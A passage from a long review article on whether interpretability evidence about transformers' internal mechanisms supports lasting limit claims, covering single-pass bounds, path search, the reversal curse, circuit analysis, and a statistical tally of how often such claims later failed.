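| About n² | Whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

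For 1,000 moves, about ten written steps would add little, while 1,000 would be enough. The result in the second row again depends on conjectures. The positive results assume a slightly modified transformer. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on trained models. In the hardest task, the model must work out which of 60 arrangements of five objects a sequence of moves produces, so guessing is right 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each move solved the task at every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the written steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without written steps did well on short sequences but failed on longer ones, and models with more layers handled longer sequences before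 failing. The models behaved as the conjecture predicts, although this can't prove it.

He and colleagues also proved that replacing the written steps with filler can't raise a model above what one pass can compute. This is compatible with the New York University experiment in which strings of dots helped, because extra tokens can allow more parallel work but not more steps in sequence.

Erasing the written steps of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop shows how much these models relied on their steps, but it doesn't establish that every transformer would need them, because nobody knows how many of the problems a transformer could in principle solve in a single pass.

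The bound on a single pass applies to an architecture of any width, but only if the number of layers is fixed and the input exceeds some length that depends on the task. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proved that some transformer with d layers can tell whether two points are connected in any network of up to 2^((d − 20)/2) points. That is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a billion for 80, which is more than would fit in any current model's input. The construction uses some attention heads that can look ahead in the input, which ordinary language models lack. Even so, a task can be impossible for long enough inputs and still be possible at every size that matters in practice.

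No trained model could disprove the TC⁰ bound, but a proof that TC⁰ contains the harder problems would leave the bound with little practical meaning. The bound does not apply to models with a variable number of layers.

### Learning to find a path

Training won't necessarily produce a suitable transformer, even when one exists. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find paths through networks of points with one-way links. Given a list of links, a starting point and a goal, the model had to name the next point on a path to the goal. Simple logical proofs have the same structure. To get from "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice can shiver", a model has to choose the step "Alice is warm-blooded" over "Alice has fur", which doesn't lead to that conclusion.

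The training data strongly affected how well the models searched. In randomly generated networks, the goal was usually one or two steps away. A model trained on these did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead, even though it had trained on such cases. Saparov and colleagues then generated networks in which every distance was equally common and shortcuts didn't help. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on new networks of up to 41 points. Someone who had studied only the first model could have concluded that transformers can't learn to search.

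To find out how the successful model worked, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what each important attention link depended on. They used these results to reconstruct the model's computation for 2,000 inputs.

Researchers found that the model searches from every point at once. At each point's position, it stores the set of points reachable from that point, and each layer merges sets that overlap. If one layer has recorded that point 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, the next can record that 1 leads to 5. The distance covered can double with every layer, so six layers could in theory cover 2⁶ = 64 steps. This procedure accounted for almost all of the trained models' answers, and the researchers did not detect it in an untrained model.

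The model often merged smaller sets than it could have, because its training never required the full distance. This explains why a model trained on distances of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 or 14 steps, but no more.

Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer model from 14 random starting points for each network size, and the share of runs that learned the task dropped to almost none as the networks grew. On networks of up to 31 points, models with more parameters reached a partial solution sooner, but they needed no less training to get from there to the full one. The researchers did not establish why.

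Writing out steps helped only partly. When the model could explore the network one point at a time, three layers were enough, but larger networks were still harder to learn. Bigger models learned this version from fewer examples but used no less computation in total.

Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers "will not solve the search task with standard training". This conclusion rests on the training results of very small models, not on the mechanism they extracted, so it is a borderline case of a limit inferred from internals. The mechanism is a correct general procedure whose reach grows exponentially with the number of layers, which by itself would suggest that deeper models can search further. A larger model didn't help Bai and colleagues with multiplication either, but different training did. Saparov and colleagues acknowledged that much larger models might learn to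 search, and suggested training on gradually harder examples or using looped transformers.

Later theory gives more support to the importance of training data than to the pessimistic forecast. The full title of *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) adds "But Only with the Right Data". *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also claims to prove that training can succeed, and attributes exponential power to depth. These proofs rely on simplifying assumptions, so they may not apply to the models that failed.

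The limit still holds for small transformers trained as in the 2024 study. The forecast for future transformers is unresolved, and it would be wrong if larger models reliably learned much larger networks from the same kind of training.

### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They worded each fact in 30 ways, always putting the name first for some facts and the description first for others. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

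| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

After training on sentences that put a name before its description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. It showed not even a weak association in that direction. GPT-3 models from 350 million parameters upwards failed in the same way, as did Llama-7B. Neither more data nor adding other facts stated in both orders helped.

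Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on questions about real people. It could name a parent of a celebrity, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time. When they asked about those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

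The failure concerns what models learn from training, not whether they understand the relation. When the prompt contains "A is B", models can infer "B is A". Models were also better at combining two new facts when the facts were in the prompt.

Evidence about how models store facts also supports this limit. Berglund and colleagues cite a study by Grosse and others (2023) that used influence functions, which estimate how much adding a training example would change a model's output. Examples with A before B influenced the prediction of B from A far more than examples with B before A. The method relies on approximations, and all the models were private. Other researchers found that editing a fact inside a model in one direction did not change it in the other. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that models they trained from scratch on artificial data failed completely to recall facts in reverse, so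 the problem is not specific to fine-tuning.

Berglund and colleagues suggested that training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington adjusts the model's representation of her name so that the model can predict the film from it. Training would not need to adjust the film's representation, because nothing in the sentence requires the model to predict her name from the film.

If so, a different training objective should help, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed questions for GLM, which was trained with a different objective, and 0% for Llama. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact.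 These models did far better on reversed questions. The researchers also explained that trillions of tokens of ordinary text don't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so even a huge collection may contain many of them in only one order.

These methods may teach the second direction separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training objectives on four tests of reversal. Models succeeded only if training had explicitly required them to predict the first item of the fact. Probes and measurements of distance between representations suggested that the models stored the two directions as distinct entries, not as one fact that they could retrieve in either direction.

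*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) presents a remedy for ordinary left-to-right models, based on the idea that Lin and colleagues used for two-step recall. If it works on large models that have seen each fact in only one order, it would be the strongest challenge to the limit so far.

None of this establishes how the leading models of 2025 and 2026 behave. The question about Tom Cruise's mother is probably no longer a useful test, since discussions of the paper have put both names in many new documents. A fair test would teach a current model invented facts in one order and ask for them in the other. It would also need relations with a proper inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of". According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), swapping A and B doesn't always produce a statement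 that follows from the original. A model might avoid the problem in practice by searching the web for the original statement, or by writing out candidate answers and recalling the statement in the familiar order.

The limit still holds for models that learn a fact in one order through ordinary left-to-right training alone. Other training objectives reduce it, so it does not apply to transformers in general. The strongest evidence for it is behavioural, which makes it another borderline case of a limit inferred from internals. A model that could reliably recall new facts in reverse after ordinary training, without reversed examples or a changed objective, would overturn it.

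### What the surviving limits share

Only the bounds on a forward pass are proven. Results from larger models therefore can't overturn them, but the reliance on proof also means that we can infer little from them about inputs of ordinary size. The other two limits rest on controlled training data. Because Berglund and colleagues invented their facts, they knew that the model had seen each one in only one order, and Saparov and colleagues generated as many networks as they needed. A lack of examples therefore can't easily explain the failures. But the same control makes the claims harder to check on commercial models, whose training data is private, so these two limits may have held partly because they have been tested less.

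All three limits hold only under stated conditions: a single pass, a fact taught in one order, or a small model with a particular kind of training. Claims that drop these conditions have fared worse. Transformers can exceed the single-pass bound by writing out steps, and they can reverse facts when trained with other objectives. Low accuracy in multiplying long numbers persists mainly where models must answer without written steps.

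The bounds come from mathematics, the reversal curse from models' answers to questions, and the limit on search from training runs, so none of the three rests mainly on evidence from inside trained models. The internal findings clearly agree with the limit only for the reversal curse. In the search experiments, the mechanism researchers found outperformed the limit they predicted.

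## The argument from mechanism to limit, premise by premise

A description of how a model works doesn't by itself show what the model can't do. To get from one to the other, a limit claim relies on up to four premises:

1. The model uses the described mechanism on the inputs tested.
2. That mechanism can't produce the ability.
3. The model has no other mechanism that prompting or light training could bring into use.
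4. Later models of the same kind won't acquire one.

In the invented weekday example, the researchers had good evidence that the model used a table and that the table had no entry for 45 days, but they had no evidence about methods the model had but wasn't using, or about later models.

The premises a claim needs depend on its scope:

| Scope | Model uses the mechanism | Mechanism can't do the task | No other mechanism | Later models won't acquire one |
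|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model as prompted | Needed | Needed | | |
| This model after any elicitation | Needed | Needed | Needed | |
| This training method | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| This architecture at any size | | | | Needed for every possible setting of the weights |

A claim about a training method has to rule out idle mechanisms because another model trained the same way might use them. A proof that covers every setting of the weights replaces the other premises for a claim about an architecture, because it holds whichever mechanism a model uses.

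### The mechanism found and the mechanism used

A claim about a model's limits concerns inputs on which the model fails, but researchers often look for mechanisms on inputs where it succeeds. Nikankin and colleagues searched for arithmetic circuits using only prompts the model completed correctly, to exclude components that weren't responsible for right answers. The circuit's high faithfulness is therefore evidence about how Llama3-8B succeeds. Their separate comparison with wrong answers provides some evidence about how it fails.

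The usual search methods also assume that a model does a task in only one way. Rai and colleagues point out that these methods average each connection's importance over the prompts and return a single circuit. If a model handled half the prompts in one way and half in another, the average would blend two mechanisms, and the procedure would not reveal it. The risk is smaller when the prompts are nearly identical. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, but this also limits how far they apply.

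Even on one set of prompts, several explanations may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that different circuits could each reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly, and that different algorithms could match its internal activity equally well. Faithfulness scores don't always identify the best candidate. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same search method and found that the one with the higher score sometimes did worse on new prompts.

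This matters less if the competing circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. When circuits differ in function, two careful teams could study the same model and infer different limits.

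In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model fails where the best-known circuit implies it should. In Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by discounting the repeated name and choosing the other. If this is all it does, it should have no basis for choosing "Mary" when both names occur twice, for instance if we add to the prompt that Mary was happy. With a third "Mary", it should choose "John".

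The table shows the average gap between the scores of the right and the wrong name. A positive gap means the right name scores higher.

| Times the right name appears | Full model | Circuit by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

A gap of 2.12 means that the model gives "Mary" about 89% of the probability it divides between the two names. It would have been wrong to infer from the published procedure that GPT-2 small can't handle two repeated names.

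The circuit did better than the full model, but only because of how the researchers tested it. Disabling everything outside the circuit also cut the connections that would have carried the information that "Mary" was repeated, so the circuit detected only the repetition of "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the original attention heads again, with some added connections. The original researchers had found the right components but described their function too narrowly.

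The summary was still informative. The full model's gap shrank with each added "Mary", so the procedure correctly identified a kind of prompt that is harder for the model.

### Weak rules that add up to an exact one

Even if a description is accurate and the model does rely on many simple rules, it doesn't follow that the model can only approximate the right answer, as remainders show.

Some of the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B respond to remainders after division by numbers such as 7, 11 and 13. Here is what three such rules could contribute to 226 − 68:

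| Divide by | 226 leaves | 68 leaves | The answer must leave | Numbers from 0 to 1,000 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 143 |
| 11 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 91 |
| 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 77 |

In the first row, 2 − 5 is −3, which wraps round to 4. Each rule alone leaves at least 77 candidates, but only 158 satisfies all three. Because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that every number from 0 to 1,000 has its own combination of remainders. Three crude rules are therefore enough to subtract exactly within this range.

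The rules don't have to be reliable either. If each remainder is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three are correct only 86% of the time. Adding remainders for 17 and 19 makes it possible to correct an error, because two different numbers up to 1,000 can share at most two of the five remainders. If one remainder is wrong, the right answer still fits the other four, while any other number fits at most three. Choosing the number that fits the most remainders therefore works whenever at most one is wrong, which is about 98% of the time.

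But 1,159 leaves the same remainders as 158 after division by 7, 11 and 13, so the three-rule version can't distinguish them. The claim that these rules can't subtract is therefore false up to 1,000 and true beyond it. That range follows from calculating what the rules can do together, not from observing that each one is simple.

None of this shows that Llama 3 combines its rules so well, and its mistakes show that it doesn't always. But in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that small networks trained on modular addition work in a similar way. Each neuron in the first layer responds to a group of possible answers, and the network combines the groups to single out one answer. The groups follow waves of different frequencies, and the number of frequencies the networks learned grew only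 logarithmically with the number of possible answers.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a related mistake, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is to assume that a model's method can't be general if it differs from the human one. A method is general if it works across the relevant inputs.

A sound argument that a mechanism can't produce an ability needs an estimate of the mechanism's range. In the search experiments, for example, the number of layers implied a maximum distance, which anyone could compare with the distance a problem required.

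### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had noticed that when they disabled the heads that copy a name to the output, other heads took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how common such compensation is in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

Researchers used 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's preferred answer, before and after the replacement.

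Suppose an attention layer adds 2 points to that score. If nothing else changed, removing its contribution would lower the score by 2. But if later layers then contribute 1.4 points more, the score falls by only 0.6. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. An experimenter who looked only at the final score would greatly underestimate how much the removed layer normally contributes.

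Only some of this compensation came from a substitute mechanism, in which a later attention layer increased its contribution. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the removal. At layer 23 of 32, this smaller reduction accounted for almost all of the compensation.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model developed backups even though it was trained without dropout.

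The Hydra effect shows that finding one working mechanism doesn't rule out others. However, McGrath and colleagues studied facts the model could already recall, so the backup mechanisms they found aren't evidence that a model has unused abilities for tasks it fails at. Better evidence for unused abilities comes from models that recovered a skill or a fact after a little retraining, or with no change to their weights.

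Backups aren't universal either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit from each of four models and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. The best replacements performed close to zero, although the search could have missed a backup spread across many components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. Both studies removed whole circuits, which may have included the backups, while McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time.

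Searching a model's components can therefore make a second mechanism less likely but can't rule one out. Researchers also have to try to elicit the ability, and the result can depend on the form of the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer a question in the required format but still shows the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to different completions. Each failed attempt strengthens the case that the ability is absent but doesn't prove it.

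### The Clock and the Pizza

Inferring a limit on later models from a mechanism assumes that training will keep producing that mechanism. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that this assumption can fail even for a simple task and a fixed set of training data. They trained small networks on addition modulo 59, where sums wrap round after 58, and found that networks with 100% accuracy had learned different algorithms.

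One method, the Clock, adds the two numbers' angles on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported a modified form of it in language models. The other method, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza, uses the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers.

An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all come to 4. The midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock, so any midpoint on that line indicates the answer 4. Opposite numbers cause a problem because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock, even when their sums differ, as with 1 + 7 and 2 + 8.

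With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still hard to tell apart. The network got around this by using six circles, each with the numbers in a different order. It got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and made no errors with all six.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much the networks could use attention. Networks with little attention usually learned the Pizza and those with more learned the Clock, with a sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition occurred at a higher level of attention. Many networks learned neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

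McCracken and colleagues reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the remainder method. They found it in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. If they are right, researchers can learn more about other networks from studying one than Zhong and colleagues' results suggest.

For a limit claim, though, the details can matter as much as the shared procedure. When Zhong and colleagues restricted each network to a single circle, the Pizza network failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on that distance. A limit inferred from the Pizza network would not have applied to the Clock network.

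Language models also differ in ways that could affect such inferences. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added. This happened without any damage to the model. In an OLMo model, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

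In models that show this pattern, information found at one layer may be partly gone by the next. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it. Much of what researchers know about circuits comes from GPT-2, so they can't assume that later models process information in the same way.

These studies show that mechanisms vary, but they don't show that every limit will disappear. A forecast about later models is more credible if it explains why training leads away from a better mechanism. The explanation suggested for the reversal curse does this and also identifies what would have to change in training.

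### What knowledge of a mechanism adds

A mechanism can show why a model's failures form a pattern and where to expect more of them, whereas an accuracy score shows only how often the model fails. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network requires using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. The single-circle test of the Pizza network meets this standard because the algorithm predicted which pairs of numbers would cause errors.

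Internal evidence can also predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where several rules fitted the training data perfectly but gave different answers on other inputs. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar ones.

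However, disabling the attention patterns showed that they sometimes suppressed the rule they predicted, so they worked as predictors even where they weren't the cause. This suggests that, at least in simple tasks like these, comparing many models may improve a forecast more than explaining in detail what causes one model's behavior.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using internal findings to design tests likely to expose a model's weaknesses. One of its examples is a translation model that may represent a person's gender directly or infer it from their profession. Both explanations can fit the original findings, but they predict different results on unfamiliar data. A predicted limit can likewise guide the choice of which inputs to test next.

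Knowing why a trained model fails can also suggest a repair, such as the running sums that Bai and colleagues added to training or the stronger location signal in the taxi model. A successful repair supports the diagnosis but also shows that the failure was avoidable.

### Which premise failed in each case

The table places each case under the premise with the clearest evidence against it. More than one premise can fail in the same case.

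| Premise that failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model works as described | Imprecise number embeddings; image details lost by CLIP; the incoherent map of Manhattan |
| The mechanism can't produce the ability | Counting letters inside tokens |
| The model has no other mechanism | Combining invented facts; plot twists after fine-tuning; knowledge removed by unlearning |
| Later models won't acquire one | The ceiling on reasoning; long multiplication; learning long-range dependencies; two-step recall in transformers; planning in language models generally |
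| None shown to have failed | Arithmetic in a single pass; knowledge filtered out of training data; learning to search; recalling facts in reverse |
| Too little evidence to tell | Extrapolating to larger numbers; physical common sense; stating hidden knowledge |

Some placements are debatable. CLIP, for example, is in the first row because Tong and colleagues measured a vector that the multimodal models didn't use, but that vector also held more detail than its similarity scores suggested, which counts against the premise that the mechanism couldn't do the task.

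The argument applies less well to claims that information is missing from a model, because a failed probe doesn't describe a mechanism. The mistake about number embeddings was to describe the models as encoding numbers only roughly.

The four premises leave out the possibility that a model writes out intermediate steps. In the arithmetic case, all four could be true of a model when it answers in a single pass, and the same model might still multiply long numbers by writing out the steps.

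## How often the claims have failed, and what the count can show

The table lists 19 limit claims, each read as broadly as its wording allows. A claim is firm if researchers stated the limit as a conclusion, tentative if they said it may exist, and implied if no named researcher stated it outright but a reader could draw it from the evidence. The last column counts calendar years from the claim to the main evidence against it, and is negative where the evidence came first. An asterisk marks a borderline case, usually because little of the evidence came from inside a model.

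| Limit claim | Year | Scope | How stated | Outcome | Years to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise number embeddings* | Unclear | Training method | Implied | Wrong about the same model | Unclear |
| Extrapolating to larger numbers* | 2019 | Training method | Firm | Undecided | |
| Physical common sense* | 2019 | Architecture | Firm | Undecided | |
| Long multiplication* | 2023 | Architecture | Tentative | Outgrown | 0 |
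| Plot twists after fine-tuning* | 2023 | Model after elicitation | Implied | Wrong about the same model | 0 |
| Recalling facts in reverse* | 2023 | Training method | Firm | Standing | |
| Counting letters inside tokens* | 2024 | Architecture | Firm | Wrong about the same model | −2 |
| Image details lost by CLIP | 2024 | Training method | Firm | Wrong about the same model | 0 |
| Incoherent map of Manhattan* | 2024 | Model as prompted | Firm | Wrong about the same model | 2 |
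| Combining invented facts | 2024 | Training method | Firm | Wrong about the same model | 1 |
| Knowledge removed by unlearning | 2024 | Model after elicitation | Firm | Wrong about the same model | 0 |
| Arithmetic in a single pass | 2024 | Architecture | Tentative | Worked round | 2 |
| Two-step recall in transformers | 2024 | Architecture | Tentative | Outgrown | 2 |
| Planning in language models generally* | 2024 | Training method | Implied | Outgrown | 1 |
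| Learning to search* | 2024 | Training method | Firm | Standing | |
| Ceiling on reasoning* | 2025 | Architecture | Tentative | Outgrown | 1 |
| Learning long-range dependencies | 2025 | Training method | Firm | Outgrown | 1 |
| Knowledge filtered out of training data* | 2025 | Model after elicitation | Firm | Standing | |
| Stating hidden knowledge | 2025 | Architecture | Firm | Undecided | |

Twelve of the 19 claims failed, meaning that they were wrong about the same model or later models outgrew them. Sorted by scope, the outcomes are:

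| Scope | Wrong about the same model | Outgrown | Worked round | Standing | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as prompted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model after elicitation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Training method | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Architecture | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

None of the seven claims about architectures is labelled "standing". Four of the five settled ones failed, compared with five of the seven settled claims about training methods. Broad claims should fail more often than narrow ones, but these groups are too small to confirm this.

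How firmly researchers stated a claim makes little visible difference either. Six of the nine settled firm claims failed, as did three of the four tentative ones. Calling a tentative claim a failure is also harsh. Biran and colleagues, for example, only raised the possibility of an inherent limitation, which was reasonable even if no such limitation exists.

For the 11 failures with a known date, the main evidence against the claim appeared in the same year as the claim in four cases, one year later in four and two years later in two. In the remaining case, the claim about letters, the evidence appeared two years before the claim. These times look short partly because most of the claims date from 2023 or later, so a reversal that takes five years could not yet have happened.

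### An interval for the failure rate

Suppose we start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k failures in n cases, the posterior distribution for the failure rate is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), whose mean is (k + 1) / (n + 2).

Leaving out the three undecided claims gives 12 failures in 16 cases, and so a Beta(13, 5) distribution. Its mean is 13/18, or 72%, and 95% of its probability lies between 50% and 90%. Other ways of counting give different results:

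| How the cases are counted | Failures | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Worked round" counts as holding | 12 of 16 | 72% | 50–90% |
| "Worked round" counts as failure | 13 of 16 | 78% | 57–93% |
| Undecided claims also count as holding | 12 of 19 | 62% | 41–81% |
| Borderline cases left out | 5 of 6 | 75% | 42–96% |
| Only "wrong about the same model" counts as failure | 7 of 16 | 44% | 23–67% |

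Reclassifying "worked round" changes little, because only one case has that label. The last row makes the largest difference. It suits a reader who only wants to know about the model studied, because an outgrown limit was true of that model. Leaving out the borderline cases also removes all three limits that still stand.

### Why the interval is too narrow

The calculation treats the 16 cases as independent random draws from all limit claims, which they are not. Failed claims are easier to find, since refutations get more attention than limits that hold. Suppose half of all limit claims fail, and a search finds 90% of the failures but only 30% of the claims that hold. Failures would then make up 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75% of the claims found, which is 12 in 16. The true failure rate could therefore be 50% even without chance error in the sample.

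The cases also overlap. The claim of a ceiling on reasoning drew on the map of Manhattan and the research on arithmetic, and two of the claims concern long multiplication. If the 16 cases contain only as much information as eight independent ones, six of them failures, the interval widens to 40–93%. The wider interval still doesn't correct for how the cases were found.

### How common limit findings are

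A count that started from every paper in a field would avoid some of these problems. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) did this for research on syntax, the rules by which words form sentences. It reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025, 140 of which examined models' internal workings, and recorded whether each of the 140 reported evidence that models have learned syntax.

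Of these papers, 79% reported clear evidence of such knowledge. The other 21%, or about 29 papers, were mixed or critical. Their findings suggest that models rely heavily on surface patterns and respond inconsistently to changes in sentence structure. Even if all of these mixed or critical papers claimed a limit, they would make up only about a fifth of this literature. Graichen and colleagues warn that researchers tend to publish positive findings, so limits could make up a larger share of all findings, including unpublished ones.

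The review can't show how many of the limits later disappeared, because it records what each paper concluded and doesn't check whether the conclusion held for later models. Its results also lean towards older systems, with BERT and its variants accounting for 58% of them. But the review's database is public, so someone could repeat the tests from all the mixed and critical papers on current models. That would give a failure rate for claims that nobody had chosen because of how they turned out.

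### Does an explanation make a failure more likely to last?

A high failure rate among limit claims doesn't show that internal evidence is useless. Most AI model failures may disappear within a few years, whether or not anyone has explained them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that a failure does not establish that the architecture makes success impossible, so a failure alone is weak evidence of a lasting limit. Internal evidence is useful if a mechanistic explanation of the failure is better evidence of such a limit than the failure alone.

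A likelihood ratio expresses this. Let E mean that researchers examined a failure and found a mechanism that they judged unable to do the task:

LR = P(E | the failure persists) / P(E | the failure disappears)

The odds that a failure with such an explanation will persist are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (LR). A ratio of 1 means that the explanation doesn't change the odds, and a ratio below 1 means that explained failures are less likely to last than others.

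In an invented example, researchers examine 200 failures and retest them on later models under the same conditions:

| | Limiting mechanism found | None found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure persists | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Failure disappears | 24 | 96 | 120 |

The likelihood ratio is (32/80) / (24/120) = 2. Before considering the explanation, the odds that a failure persists are 80 to 120, a probability of 40%. An explanation doubles the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. The explanation is informative, but 43% of explained failures still disappear. The count of 19 claims could therefore look bad even if explanations were useful.

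The uncertainty in this ratio also depends on sample size. The 95% interval in this example runs from about 1.3 to 3.1. With 50 failures in the same proportions, it would run from 0.8 to 4.9, so the researchers could not rule out that the explanations are uninformative.

No published study appears to have measured this ratio. It can't be calculated from the 19 claims, because they include no comparison group of failures that nobody had explained.

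The closest thing to such a group comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest that collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the tasks with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. When the prompt included one solved example, the four remaining declines also levelled off or reversed.

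Seven of the 11 trends therefore failed to continue, and the same calculation as before gives an interval of 35–85%. This overlaps heavily with the interval for limit claims, and the two groups differ in what counts as a reversal, so the comparison can't show whether explanations help. A trend can turn upwards while the model still fails. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that on three of the tasks that recovered, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones.

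### Predictions about new inputs

Evidence from a model's internals has predicted whether it would succeed or fail on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price was both above a lower limit and below an upper one.

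The researchers first located the activations that held these intermediate results on ordinary prompts. For each new prompt, they copied the corresponding activations into several prompts that the model had already answered correctly. If the answers changed as they should, the model had probably worked out the intermediate result correctly, so the method predicted a correct answer to the new prompt.

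The researchers compared the internal method with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its own answer. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers changed the currency format, confidence scored 0.63 and the internal method 0.86. When the model had to complete a sentence with the right name and the names came from another language, confidence scored 0.77 and the internal method nearly 1.

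The internal method did best in eight of ten such settings. Its advantage depended on knowing the mechanism. Huang and colleagues report that it did no better than confidence on a broad set of exam questions for which they only roughly understood what the model does. The method also needs the model's activations on each new prompt, so it can flag an answer that is likely to be wrong but can't predict whether a later model will succeed.

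Some internal evidence tracks performance less closely. Graichen and colleagues found that models handle some aspects of syntax much better than others, but probing studies reported success at similar rates for all of them. No one could have predicted from the probing results alone which aspects models handle poorly.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains one model to read a single reasoning trace from another and predict, for example, whether the other model would answer consistently if run again. The forecasts were better than those of probes at a single location, and the forecaster also worked on variants from the same family without further training. But it starts as a copy of the model it predicts and learns from examples, so it can succeed without anyone having described a mechanism.

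### Predictions about abilities that have not yet appeared

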